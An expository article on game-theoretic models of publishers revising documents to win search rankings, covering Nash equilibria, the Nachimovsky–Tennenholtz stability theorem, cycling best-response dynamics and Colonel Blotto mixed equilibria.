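# Publisher competition for search ranking as a strategic game

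## What publishers compete for, and how a game describes it

Search engine optimisation means revising a document so that a search engine ranks it higher for chosen queries. Ties aside, only one document can rank first for a query, so one writer's gain is usually another's loss, and writers have reason to respond to each other's revisions by revising their own documents. Since 2015 a group of researchers, most of them at the Technion in Haifa, has studied this contest using game theory, the mathematics of situations in which what each party gets depends on what the others do. They use "publisher" to mean anyone who writes a document and wants it ranked first, whether a company, a newspaper or an individual with a web page.

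Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz (2024), in *On the Power of Strategic Corpus Enrichment in Content Creation Games*, use the Paris Olympic Games as an example of a subject with several aspects that people search for: events, venues and participants. In an invented case, suppose three sites each have one page about the Games, and the search engine gives the top place for each query to the page with the largest share of its text on that query. Site A starts with 50% of its page on events, 30% on venues and 20% on participants. Site B has 30%, 50% and 20%, and site C has 25%, 25% and 50%. Site A therefore ranks first for events, B for venues and C for participants.

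After seeing the ranking, A cuts events to 31%, because its nearest rival there has only 30%, and raises venues to 51%. A is now first for two queries and B for none. B responds with 32% on events and 52% on venues and takes both queries. A then gives up on venues and puts 33% on events and 51% on participants, which takes the events query from B and the participants query from C. C has lost its only first place without changing its page, so it now has an incentive to change it.

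None of these edits addressed what a reader needs to know about the Olympics. The rankings would be stable if each site devoted its whole page to a different query, because no site could then overtake another. But sites that react only to the last ranking may not reach that outcome. Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) gave students a similar task in *Ranking-Incentivized Document Manipulations for Multiple Queries*. Over ten rounds, each student wrote and revised a text of up to 150 words on a topic, seeing after each round how all the entries had ranked for each of three queries.

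### Corpus, query and ranker

The corpus is the set of documents that a search system can retrieve. A user enters a query, a few words describing what they want to know. The ranker is the rule that scores documents for that query and puts them in order. Working rankers combine many signals, including how often the query's words occur, the document's length, a neural network's estimate of how similar the document is to the query and, on the Web, the links between pages. The game models use only the document's content. In the Olympic case, the score depends on emphasis, the share of a document given to one query, and the shares in one document sum to at most 1. The multiple-query game adds a peak value beyond which more emphasis no longer raises the score, because a page that repeats the query's words too often starts to look like spam.

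Most rankers are based on the probability ranking principle (PRP), Robertson's 1977 rule that documents should be ranked by their probability of being relevant. For a given corpus, this order serves users best if they all value results in the same way and the relevance of one document does not depend on the others. In *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*, Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017) point out that the principle treats the corpus as fixed, while on the Web each ranking gives publishers a reason to change their documents before the next search.

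Kurland and Tennenholtz (2022), in *Competitive Search*, give a toy example. A publisher's page is one of many that cover topic A and the only one that covers topic B. The publisher cares about queries on A, finds the page ranked low for them, and deletes the part on B to make the page more focused. The ranking may have been right for everyone who asked about A, but the corpus now has nothing on B.

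In generative search, the user sees a written answer instead of a ranked list. The system retrieves documents for the user's question, and a language model writes an answer from them, usually citing some of its sources. Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, model publishers who compete for that citation, or attribution, instead of a place in the list. Publishers can also influence the wording of the answer. If the system passes only the few closest documents to the language model, a publisher still has to do well in retrieval to be cited or to influence the wording.

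### Two publishers, two queries

A game in normal form consists of a list of players, the strategies available to each, and the payoff each receives for every combination of strategies. Here the players are publishers, a strategy is a document, and a publisher's payoff is the number of first-place rankings its document receives. The ranker is part of the rules rather than a player, so changing it changes the game even if the publishers stay the same.

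The smallest useful example comes from Ben Basat and colleagues. Two publishers each write about one of two topics, events or venues. The ranker follows the probability ranking principle (PRP), and when both documents match the query's topic, it picks one at random for first place. Suppose 60% of queries are about events and 40% are about venues. A publisher alone on a topic gets all of its queries, and two publishers on the same topic split them. In each cell of the payoff table, the first number is publisher 1's payoff and the second is publisher 2's.

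| | Publisher 2 writes on events | Publisher 2 writes on venues |
|---|---|---|
| **Publisher 1 writes on events** | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| **Publisher 1 writes on venues** | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.2 |

A player's best response is the strategy with the highest payoff, given what the other players are doing. If publisher 2 writes on events, publisher 1 gets 0.3 by also writing on events and 0.4 by writing on venues, so venues is the best response. If publisher 2 writes on venues, publisher 1's best response is events, which gets it 0.6 instead of 0.2.

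A pure Nash equilibrium, or stable outcome, is a set of documents, one per publisher, in which no publisher can gain by changing only its own document. The game in the table has two, and in each, one publisher writes about events and the other about venues. Each publisher prefers the equilibrium in which it writes about events, but the game does not determine which one will occur.

Publishers may also choose at random. In a mixed equilibrium, each draws its document from a fixed distribution, and none could do better on average with another choice. In this game, each publisher writes on events with probability 0.8. Against such a rival, writing on events has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36, and writing on venues has the same expected payoff, 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.36. The two publishers choose the same topic 68% of the time, which lowers their expected joint payoff to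 0.72, from 1 when they always choose different topics.

That fall also matters to users, because Ben Basat and colleagues assume that a publisher earns exactly what the user gains from the top document. Under this assumption, 0.72 is also the share of queries that return a relevant document. The price of anarchy is the best attainable total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium, which here is 1/0.72, or about 1.39. Ben Basat and colleagues prove that under the PRP it never exceeds 1.5 when there are two publishers and each document covers one topic. Kurland and Tennenholtz acknowledge that in practice the interests of users and publishers are not so closely aligned.

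In 1950 John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players, each with finitely many strategies, has at least one equilibrium if players may choose at random. There is no such guarantee for stable outcomes in pure strategies. The guarantee for mixed strategies also requires a finite list of documents, and a publisher who can split a page in any proportion has infinitely many to choose from. Publishers can do this in the game of Nachimovsky and colleagues, where a stable outcome exists for some combinations of publishers, queries and peak value but not for others.

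Even when a stable outcome exists, publishers may not find it. In best-response dynamics, publishers take turns switching to the document that does best against the current ones. In the table's example, this process reaches a stable outcome after one move. If both publishers start on events, the first to move switches to venues, and then neither wants to move again. The Olympic sites were following the same process, but they can keep cycling even though a stable outcome, the truce, is available.

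### Why only first place pays

In most of these models, a publisher is rewarded only if its document ranks first. In *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (Raifer, Raiber and colleagues, 2017), for instance, a publisher receives 1 for a round in which its document ranks first and 0 otherwise, minus a small penalty for revising the document.

The modellers justify their focus on first place mainly by the fact that users look mostly at the top results. Ben Basat and colleagues cite research in which users often preferred rewording a query to reading further down the list, and Madmon, Pipano and colleagues (2023) justify their own first-place model by the same habit in *The Search for Stability*. Ben Basat and colleagues also argue that the first result can stand in for the rest, because its relevance correlates at above 0.5 with average precision over the first 1,000 results, a standard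 measure of the quality of a whole list.

These are good reasons to give first place a great deal of weight, but weaker reasons to give second place none, since a correlation a little above 0.5 leaves most of the variation in list quality unexplained. Giving second place no weight also makes payoffs in the model jump. In the Olympic case, a lead of one percentage point was worth a whole query. Madmon and colleagues trace the instability of the PRP in their model to this kind of discontinuity.

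The endless races may not depend on rewarding only the top-ranked publisher. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward that falls with rank and still finds games that need not settle. But its ranking functions also promote variety among the results, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward.

### What users lose when documents never settle

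Nachimovsky and colleagues argue that without a stable outcome, publishers could keep revising their documents endlessly to compete with each other, and the top-ranked documents would keep changing for the sake of rank rather than for editorial reasons. A user who repeats a search a week later may find a different page first, or the same page with a section removed, although nothing about the subject has changed.

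Madmon and colleagues tested this in simulations where publishers are also penalized for straying from the document they would prefer to write. For any fixed set of documents, the PRP puts the most relevant one first, and no other ranker can do better for users. It loses that advantage once publishers respond to the ranking. Under a smoother ranker, which spreads first place over several documents in proportion to a score, the dynamics settled in almost every run and users did better than under the PRP. Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz also argue for stability because a search service depends on publishers continuing to write and needs a stable outcome to keep them.

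But a stable outcome can still give poor search results. If the query shares in the table were 70% and 30%, each publisher would get 0.35 from sharing events, more than the 0.3 from having venues to itself. The only stable outcome would then have both publishers on events, and three queries in ten would find no relevant document. In simulations of generative search, Dekel and colleagues similarly found that stable mechanisms did not reliably produce higher welfare, and in some cases produced much less. It seems best for a designer to treat stability as one goal and weigh it against the content of the documents publishers settle on.

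### Three ways of adding documents

Researchers and search companies describe three different acts as adding documents to a corpus, and a result about one does not apply to the others.

In the basic models, each publisher places one document in the corpus and then revises it. With n publishers there are n competing documents, and that number grows only if more publishers enter.

A publisher may also add several documents. Ordinary sites do this legitimately when they give each subject its own page, but the practice starts to become abusive when the pages exist only for the ranker. Google's spam policies prohibit, among other practices, running several websites with slight variations in address and home page, publishing city-specific pages that all funnel visitors to one place, and generating large numbers of pages that add nothing for users, with AI tools or otherwise. In a game, one player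 then controls several documents and can target a different query with each. This removes the constraint that drove the Olympic sites, which was having to dilute a single page to cover several queries.

The search operator can add documents too. Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz propose static documents, which the operator writes, never revises, and does not want to win. The best static document for a query sets the minimum emphasis a publisher must give that query to match it, like a reserve price in an auction. The number of publishers and the ranker stay the same, but a page that spreads its emphasis thinly no longer wins. The purpose is to create a stable outcome where there was none.

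### From spam to a game of several queries

Earlier work on "adversarial retrieval" was mostly about detecting spam. *The probability ranking principle is not optimal in adversarial retrieval settings* (Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2015) studied the incentives of all publishers, including those who break no rules, and proved that the principle can be suboptimal once publishers respond to it. The 2017 journal version extended the analysis, with documents on one topic or on two in equal parts. In the same year, Raifer and colleagues studied repeated competition for a single query among publishers who do not know the ranker and can learn about it only from past rankings. Both their theory and their competitions between students suggested that publishers herd, with losers making their documents more like the last winner. When publishers compete for one query and know the ranker, a stable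 outcome exists because everyone can write the document that scores highest. In 2024, Nachimovsky and colleagues studied competition for several queries, let publishers divide a document among the queries in any proportion, and found that a stable outcome was not guaranteed.

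## The basic game: n publishers, m queries and a peak value p

In 2024, Nachimovsky and colleagues introduced the game G = ⟨n, m, p⟩, where n is the number of publishers, m is the number of queries, and p is the peak value, the emphasis at which a document scores highest for a query.

Each publisher writes one document, which the model represents as a list of m numbers, (d¹, d², …, dᵐ), where dʲ is the emphasis on query j. Each number is between 0 and 1, and their sum is at most 1. An Olympics page with half its text on events, 30% on venues and nothing on participants is (0.5, 0.3, 0). The remaining fifth of the text is not relevant to any of the three queries. Nachimovsky and colleagues suggest that one way to measure emphasis on a real page is the share of its text that a reader would mark as relevant to the query.

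The ranker gives a document the score f(dʲ) for query j. The function f rises as emphasis goes from 0 to a single peak at p, then falls from p to 1. It is the same for every query and every publisher. The publisher with the highest score for a query wins it, and a publisher's payoff is the number of queries it wins. Publishers who tie for the highest score split the query evenly. If nobody has written about a query, all n publishers tie on it with an emphasis of 0 and share it, so payoffs always add up to m.

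The exact shape of f does not matter, because only first place is rewarded. This means only the order of the scores counts, and below p any rising curve puts the documents in the same order. Above p, extra emphasis uses space without raising the score. Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz let the score stay level above p instead of falling, and the results are the same.

### What p stands for

A document can reach the peak on at most k queries, where k is 1/p rounded down to a whole number. If p is 0.5, k is 2. If p is 0.3, k is 3, and a tenth of the document is left over.

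The peak represents the point where a ranker that also measures document quality starts to penalize a page for keyword stuffing, which Google defines as filling a page with keywords or numbers to manipulate rankings. Some older scoring formulas have a peak even without a quality measure. One of them gives its highest score when the weights of the words in the document are in the same proportions as those in the query.

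The penalty in the model is milder than the one search engines threaten, because too much emphasis on a query lowers the score for that query only. Google (2024) warned that sites violating its spam policies may rank lower or not appear at all, so a publisher could lose every query at once. The same outcomes are stable under either penalty, since no publisher gains by going above p.

At p = 1 there is no penalty, and a page entirely about one query outscores every page that also covers something else. This is the classical case, in which the ranker scores pages by relevance alone, as it did for the Olympic sites.

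Nachimovsky and colleagues do not estimate p for any ranker in use, so the theorem below is hard to apply to a particular search engine. Kurland and Tennenholtz note that simple stuffing can still distort the scores of both older and neural rankers. If those rankers have a peak, it may well lie above the emphasis that readers prefer.

### Why one query is easy

With one query and a known peak, a stable outcome is trivial, since all n publishers can write the top-scoring document and receive 1/n of the query each. The same holds for several queries if they all fit on one page at the peak, that is, if p is at most 1/m. Every publisher then writes (p, p, …, p) and receives m/n. In 2026 Reinman and colleagues still described competition for a single query as the standard setting for game-theoretic work on search, but that setting leaves out what makes the general game difficult. When the queries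 don't all fit, each publisher must neglect some of them, and a publisher can easily win a query that its rivals neglect.

### When a stable outcome exists

Nachimovsky and colleagues give a complete answer. If there are at least as many publishers as queries (m ≤ n), a stable outcome exists for every p. If there are more queries than publishers, one exists if and only if

p ≤ 1/⌈2m/n − 1⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The table gives the highest p that allows a stable outcome.

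| | 3 queries | 4 queries | 6 queries | 10 queries | 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2 publishers** | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/9 | 1/19 |
| **3 publishers** | any p | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/13 |
| **4 publishers** | any p | any p | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/9 |
| **5 publishers** | any p | any p | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/7 |
| **10 publishers** | any p | any p | any p | any p | 1/3 |

The limit depends only on the ratio of queries to publishers. It is greater than n/(2m) and at most n/(2m − n). When queries far outnumber publishers, these bounds are close together and the limit is roughly n/(2m), so doubling the number of queries alone roughly halves it.

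The limit on p drops more abruptly when queries begin to outnumber publishers, and beyond that point it is never higher than 1/2. For example, with ten publishers and ten queries, a stable outcome exists for any p, but adding an eleventh query lowers the limit to 1/2. The classical ranker, with p = 1, therefore has a stable outcome only if there are at least as many publishers as queries.

A search engine could in principle lower p by penalising concentration sooner, but this would make the results worse for its users. With 4 publishers and 20 queries, the ranker would have to stop rewarding emphasis on a query once it takes up a ninth of the page. Someone who searched for one of the queries would then get a top page with only about 11% of its text on that query.

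### Where the limit comes from

The proof relies on two properties that Nachimovsky and colleagues derive for stable outcomes when queries outnumber publishers. The winner of every query must be at the peak, and no publisher can be the sole winner of more than one query.

To see why winners must be at the peak, suppose the best document for some query has an emphasis below p. Another publisher is putting emphasis p on a query it shares, where it gets half the query or less. It can move that emphasis to the first query and win all of it. If two publishers tie below the peak, either can win the query outright by adding a little emphasis, taken from a query it is losing or from one it wins alone with more emphasis than it needs.

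There is an exception when two publishers tie on everything. With three queries and p = 0.4, both can write (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The winning emphasis on the last query is only half the peak, but a publisher must drop below 0.4 on one of the others to win it outright, so it gains half a query and loses half. Nachimovsky and colleagues use this profile in their theorem for two publishers, although their general proof sketch, read literally, excludes it. This does not affect the limit on p, because they treat the two-publisher case separately.

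The restriction on sole wins is based on a move that Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz write out in their appendix. Suppose every winner is at the peak. Each publisher then wins k queries and has 1 − kp left, too little to reach the peak on another. A rival can therefore have at most 1 − kp on a query it is losing, so a sole winner can cut back from p to slightly more than 1 − kp and still win. This frees almost p − (1 − kp).

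To tie for one more query, the publisher needs p and already has 1 − kp that is winning it nothing, so it is short by p − (1 − kp). Trimming one sole win frees slightly less than that, because the publisher must stay ahead of the rival on that query. Trimming two frees more than enough. A publisher with two sole wins can therefore always keep both and add a share of a third query, so the outcome is not stable.

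The limit follows by counting. The n publishers can reach the peak nk times in total. At most n queries can have a sole winner, and each of the other m − n needs at least two publishers at the peak. Together the queries therefore require publishers to reach the peak at least n + 2(m − n) = 2m − n times, so nk ≥ 2m − n. Dividing by n gives k ≥ 2m/n − 1, which is the theorem's condition in terms of k. It can also be written n(k + 1) ≥ 2m.

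### How to construct a stable outcome

When p is within the limit, Nachimovsky and colleagues build a stable outcome by filling the documents one query at a time.

1. Start with every document empty, and round 1/p down to get k.
2. Let publisher 1 pick the query that has the fewest publishers at the peak so far and give it an emphasis of p. Let publisher 2 do the same, taking publisher 1's choice into account, and continue through publisher n.
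3. Repeat step 2 until there have been k rounds.

Because each publisher goes where there is least competition, the queries end up with nearly equal numbers of winners.

With four publishers, six queries and p = 1/2, k is 2. This case is exactly at the limit, because 4 × 3 = 2 × 6. In the first round, publishers 1 to 4 take queries 1 to 4. In the second, publisher 1 takes query 5 and publisher 2 takes query 6. Every query now has one publisher at the peak, so publishers 3 and 4 each have to join another publisher, and they choose queries 1 and 2.

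| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Query 4 | Query 5 | Query 6 | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Publisher 1** | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 | 1.5 |
| **Publisher 2** | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1.5 |
| **Publisher 3** | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| **Publisher 4** | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

Each publisher wins one query alone and shares the win on another. Publisher 1 could cut query 5 from 50% of its page to 1% and still win it, because nobody else mentions it. Tying on any other query takes 50% of the page, so the remaining 99% has room for one tie, which publisher 1 already has, and is 1% short of a second. If publisher 1 dropped query 5 altogether, it would have room for two ties, but all four publishers would then tie on query 5 with nothing written about it, and publisher 1 would get at most ½ + ½ + ¼ = 1.25. The other three are in the same position, so no publisher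 can gain by deviating.

A small change to p or m would remove the stable outcome. At p = 0.51, a document could reach the peak on only one query, so the four publishers would cover only four of the six queries. Adding a seventh query would also remove the stable outcome, because the limit would fall to 1/3.

The published steps leave two details open. One is which query to pick when several are equally uncovered. If publisher 3 had joined query 4 instead of query 1 in the second round, and publisher 4 had then joined query 1, publisher 2 would have remained the sole winner of queries 2 and 6 and could have profitably deviated. The choices must therefore leave no publisher with more than one sole win.

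The other detail is where to put leftover emphasis when 1/p is not a whole number. With two publishers, three queries and p = 0.4, the steps give (0.4, 0, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.4, 0), and each publisher gets 1.5. Publisher 1 can get 2 by switching to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), since an emphasis of 0.2 still wins the third query when its rival has nothing there. Each publisher can prevent such a switch by putting its spare 0.2 on the query that the other wins alone. Publisher 1 would then need more than 0.2 to win the third query, which would bring its total emphasis above 1. The case with at least as many publishers as queries needs the same fix, because the paper's profile gives each publisher a single query and leaves the rest of the page empty, which can fail if p is below 1. The theorem still holds in both cases.

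Publishers can have unequal payoffs in a stable outcome. If a fifth publisher joins the four above, the same steps leave two publishers with 1.5 queries each and three with 1 each. With two publishers and more than two queries, payoffs in a stable outcome must be equal, because a publisher who was behind could copy the other's document and get m/2.

### Two publishers and four queries

With two publishers and four queries, and again p = 1/2, the condition fails because 2 × 3 is less than 2 × 4. The obvious arrangement is to divide the queries, with publisher 1 writing (½, ½, 0, 0) and publisher 2 writing (0, 0, ½, ½). Each wins two queries alone.

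Publisher 1 can do better with (0.01, 0.01, 0.5, 0.48). It still wins the first two queries because publisher 2 has nothing on them. It now also ties for the third, which raises its payoff from 2 to 2.5. The 48% on the fourth query wins nothing, but there is no better use for it. Readers who enter either of the first two queries now get a page with 1% of its text on what they wanted, down from 50%.

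No other pair of documents is stable either. The two publishers divide four queries, so at least one of them earns 2 or less, and that publisher can always get at least 2.5 by changing its document. In most cases, it can give up the query its rival emphasises most and put slightly more than the rival on each of the other three. This fits on one page because the publisher puts nothing on the query it gives up, and it wins three queries. The only exception is when the rival is at the peak on two queries, where nobody can beat it. The rival then has nothing on the other two, so the 1% trick earns 2.5.

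The 1% trick works because nothing else in the corpus covers those queries. On the Web, a page that barely mentions a subject would normally rank below some third party's page. The model includes only the n competitors' documents, so it fits a narrow commercial niche better than a broad subject. Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz add static documents to represent the missing third-party pages.

### The budget of one page

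Emphasis is a share of the page, so a longer page has no advantage and every addition dilutes the rest. This assumption is reasonable for a ranker that corrects for length, but less so if the ranker counts mentions or if the same passage can answer two queries. In the students' competitions run by Nachimovsky and colleagues, the three queries were different wordings of one need. Under one of the two rankers, a single document usually won all three, and documents tended to grow longer over the rounds before a win. In the model, giving a publisher more room than one page allows is equivalent to lowering p. Treating the emphasis budget as strict therefore probably makes closely related queries look less stable than they are.

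The instability in G arises partly because publishers can divide their budgets freely, moving any amount from one query to another. Bichler and Ghosh (2026), in *The Complexity of Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Games with Player-Specific Values*, analyse contests of the same form in which each player distributes indivisible units. If every player has just one unit and ties split evenly, a stable outcome always exists, even when players value the prizes differently. The equivalent in search is a rule that each page may cover only one query. Under the classical ranker with more queries than publishers, that rule would guarantee a stable outcome, whereas G has none.

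### Equal values and split ties

In G every query is worth the same to everyone. Real queries differ in how many people enter them and how much those people spend. Suppose query 1 in the four-publisher table were worth 3 and each of the others were worth 1. Publisher 2 gets 1/2 from its shared win on query 2. If it moved that emphasis to query 1, it would split 3 with two other publishers and get 1. The outcome would therefore no longer be stable, even though n, m and p are unchanged.

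Equilibria are harder to find when values differ between publishers. Bichler and Ghosh prove that finding even an approximate mixed equilibrium is then PPAD-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. This holds even when each player has only three units. The proof concerns the worst case, so everyday contests may be easier. But if computing an equilibrium is this hard in general, there is little reason to assume that publishers will find one by trial and error.

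Splitting ties evenly makes a large difference to the game. If every tied publisher got full credit, G would be trivial, because all n could write the same page and each would win all m queries. Pollatos and Kontogiannis (2026) prove a much more general result for whole-number budgets in *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games*. With full credit for every tied winner, a stable outcome exists and an algorithm can find it efficiently, even if players have different budgets and values. With even splitting and player-specific values, finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard with as few as five players. Splitting is the better model for a ranked list because only one page can be at the top at a time.

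### A known ranker with a single peak

The theorem assumes that publishers know p. Reinman and colleagues defend the same kind of assumption in their model. They want to know how a ranking function affects publishers' incentives, which would be hard to separate from the effect of publishers' mistakes if publishers could be wrong about the function. Without the assumption, the analysis would need Bayesian games, in which players act on beliefs about what they cannot observe. Madmon and colleagues assume that publishers know what users are looking for, and argue that this is realistic in a niche where a few specialists compete.

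The failure of the two-publisher case does not depend on knowing p. Publisher 1 has to see its rival's page, keep slightly ahead on two queries and copy the rival's emphasis on a third. A stable outcome depends more on knowing p, because a publisher who shares a query at 50% and does not know that this is the peak may well try 55%. Ignorance of p therefore seems more likely to add revisions than to prevent them.

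In the single-query game of Raifer and colleagues, publishers herd because they don't know where the peak is. If a document with an emphasis of 0.2 ranks below one with 0.6, the peak cannot be at 0.2 or lower. A publisher that wants to limit its worst possible regret then moves to the nearest document that could still be the best, which brings it closer to the last winner.

The assumption that rankers have a single peak is doubtful. Raifer and colleagues acknowledge that the most effective rankers do not have one, and neither did the rankers in the competitions of Nachimovsky and colleagues. Both groups reply that publishers may still behave as if there were a peak. The students did seem wary of adding too many query words, but they had been warned against keyword stuffing, so their caution is weak evidence of how they thought the ranker worked.

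### Free revision

In G a publisher can rewrite its page as often as it likes for free. A flat fee for each revision can reduce this rewriting. In the game with two publishers and four queries, the best deviation from the even division gains half a query, so if the fee were higher than that, both publishers would leave their pages alone.

A cost that grows with the distance from the publisher's preferred document can do the opposite. Madmon and colleagues show this with two publishers and one query, the setting that was trivially stable above. Documents lie on a line from 0 to 1, with the ideal answer at 1 and both publishers' preferred document at 0. The document closer to 1 ranks first. A publisher's payoff is its chance of ranking first minus a cost of, say, 0.6 times the square of its document's distance from 0.

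If both publishers stay at 0, each gets 0.5, and either can move to 0.1, win outright and get 0.994. If both are at 1, each gets 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 and would do better at 0. If one is ahead, it can always reduce its cost by moving closer to 0 while keeping a smaller lead. The one behind wins nothing and still bears a cost, unless it is already at 0. No pair of documents is stable, and Madmon and colleagues prove the same for any cost factor above one half. Dekel and colleagues also include a cost factor in their model of generated answers, and set it to 0.5 in their main simulations.

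## Endless revision, randomised documents and publishers with several documents

In a game with no stable outcome, best-response dynamics never settle, because some publisher can always gain by revising. They may also fail to settle when a stable outcome exists. *Competitive Retrieval* (Nachimovsky, Raiber and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper that introduced the game, gives an example with a peak value of 1/2, which is exactly the limit for its two publishers and three queries. In one stable outcome, both publishers write (0.5, 0.5, 0) and take 1.5 queries each.

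### A cycle of six revisions

Publisher 1 starts with (0.3, 0.4, 0) and publisher 2 with (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). They take turns picking a document that wins as many queries as possible against the other's current one. The table shows the new document in bold.

| | Publisher 1 | Publisher 2 | Queries won by 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | (0.3, 0.4, 0) | (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 2 and 1 |
| **Move 1** | (0.3, 0.4, 0) | **(0.4, 0.5, 0.1)** | 0 and 3 |
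| **Move 2** | **(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)** | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | 2 and 1 |
| **Move 3** | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | **(0, 0.4, 0.3)** | 1 and 2 |
| **Move 4** | **(0.1, 0.5, 0.4)** | (0, 0.4, 0.3) | 3 and 0 |
| **Move 5** | (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) | **(0.2, 0.3, 0.5)** | 1 and 2 |
| **Move 6** | **(0.3, 0.4, 0)** | (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 2 and 1 |

At the start, 30% of publisher 1's page is about none of the queries, so publisher 2 has enough room to beat it on all three. Publisher 2's new page has no unused space, and publisher 1 cannot beat it on every query. Publisher 1 gives up the second query, where publisher 2's page is strongest, and wins the other two. Publisher 2 then gives up the first query and wins the second and third, but 30% of its new page is again unused.

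Nachimovsky and colleagues stop after move 3. By then the documents are the same as at the start, except that the publishers have swapped roles and queries 1 and 3 have swapped places. Three more moves of the same kind bring back the original documents. Someone who searches for query 1 after move 3 finds a top page with half its text on the subject, but after move 4 only a tenth of the top page's text is on it.

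The cycle depends on which document a publisher picks when several are equally good. At move 2, publisher 1 could also have won two queries with (0.5, 0, 0.5). Publisher 2 could then have won at most 1.5, for instance by copying that document, after which neither publisher could have gained by revising. The example therefore proves only that revision can go on forever, not that it usually will. Nachimovsky and colleagues conclude that reaching a stable outcome may require outside intervention, for example by the search engine. Static documents are one such intervention and restore convergence under some conditions.

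The cycle also shows that this is not a potential game. A potential game has a single function of all the documents, called the potential, that rises by exactly as much as the moving publisher gains. Profitable moves therefore always raise the potential and can never lead back to an earlier set of documents. In the table, the moving publishers gain 2, 2, 1, 2, 2 and 1 queries, or 10 in total. A potential would have to be 10 higher after move 6 than at the start, although the documents are the same, so no potential exists. A weaker kind of potential, which only has to rise whenever the mover gains, is impossible for the same reason. The lack of a potential matters because showing that a game has one is a standard way to prove that best-response dynamics converge.

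### Colonel Blotto

Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz point out that the ranking game is a form of Colonel Blotto, which Émile Borel described in 1921. Two commanders each divide an army among several battlefields, and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it. In the ranking game, queries are the battlefields and emphasis is the troops. The classical version, in which more troops always help, corresponds to a peak value of p = 1. A lower peak value limits how many troops are useful on any one battlefield.

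Boix-Adserà, Edelman and Jayanti note in *The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game* (2020) that Borel's paper was also the first in game theory to describe pure and mixed strategies. With two equal armies and more than two equally valuable battlefields, no fixed division is safe, because an opponent who knows it can win every battlefield but one. The commanders therefore have to be unpredictable. Borel and Jean Ville found equilibria for three battlefields in 1938, and Oliver Gross and Robert Wagner found them for any number in 1950.

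In the best-known equilibrium, the share of a page that a publisher devotes to each of the m queries is uniform on [0, 2/m], so every value in that range is equally likely. Each share averages 1/m, so the m shares add up to 1 on average. But they must add up to 1 on every page, so the publisher cannot draw them independently.

With an even number of queries, the publisher can pair them, draw x for one query in each pair and give the other 2/m − x. With three queries, the publisher draws x between 0 and 2/3 for the first. If x is below 1/3, the other two get x + 1/3 and 2/3 − 2x. Otherwise they get x − 1/3 and 4/3 − 2x. A draw of 0.1, for example, gives a page of about (0.10, 0.43, 0.47). Each share is uniform on [0, 2/3], and the three sum to 1. For a larger odd number, the publisher can treat three queries this way on a smaller scale and pair the rest.

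To see that this is an equilibrium, suppose a rival puts emphasis y on some query. The rival beats a uniform draw from [0, 2/m] with probability my/2, or with certainty once y reaches 2/m. Its emphases across all queries add up to at most 1, so it can expect to win at most m/2 queries. Randomising in the same way as its opponent gives it m/2, so it can't gain by switching to another strategy. Bichler and Ghosh (2026), in *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games*, use the same argument for armies of different sizes. They note that with two equal armies and three equal battlefields, the allocation to each battlefield is uniformly distributed in every equilibrium.

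The argument also applies to the ranking game if p is at least 2/m. In that case, no draw goes above the peak, so the ranker orders the documents by emphasis, as in the classical game. A rival gains nothing by going above the peak, because it beats any draw at the peak. If p is below 2/m, some draws would go above the peak and the calculation no longer holds.

The game with two publishers, four queries and p = 1/2 has no stable outcome, but it does have the uniform mixed equilibrium because p = 2/m. Each publisher's emphasis on each query varies between 0 and 1/2, and each publisher wins two queries on average. With four queries, stable outcomes exist up to p = 1/3 and the uniform equilibrium starts at p = 1/2. Between those values, the publishers would need some other way of randomising.

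The top page for a query is the one with the larger of two independent draws. On average, the larger of two uniform draws is two thirds of the way up the range, so the expected winning emphasis is 2/3 × 2/m = 4/(3m), or 1/3 with four queries. If the two publishers instead divided the queries between them and filled their pages, the winning emphasis would be 2/m, or 1/2. Randomising gives readers a third less emphasis than they could have had, and the results vary from search to search. In a quarter of cases both draws are in the lower half of the range, so less than 25% of the top page's text is on the query.

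### More than two publishers

Boix-Adserà and colleagues found equilibria for games with several equally strong players. In the ranking game with n publishers and m queries of equal value, these equilibria have no emphasis above n/m, and the probability that a publisher puts at most x on a given query is (mx/n)^(1/(n−1)). For two publishers, this is again the uniform distribution. Low values become much more common as the number of publishers grows. With four publishers and eight queries, for example, the average emphasis is 1/8, but half of all draws are below 1/16 and a few are close to 1/2. Each publisher puts little emphasis on most queries and concentrates on a few, which change from draw to draw.

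The formula makes the highest of the n − 1 rival draws uniform on [0, n/m]. Each extra unit of emphasis then raises the chance of winning by the same amount on every query, so no document wins more than m/n queries on average. The result again holds in the ranking game if no draw can exceed the peak, which now means p ≥ n/m. The expected winning emphasis is n²/((2n − 1)m). With four publishers and eight queries, it is about 0.29, compared with 0.5 if the publishers divided the queries evenly. As the number of publishers grows, readers get about half the emphasis that an even division would give them.

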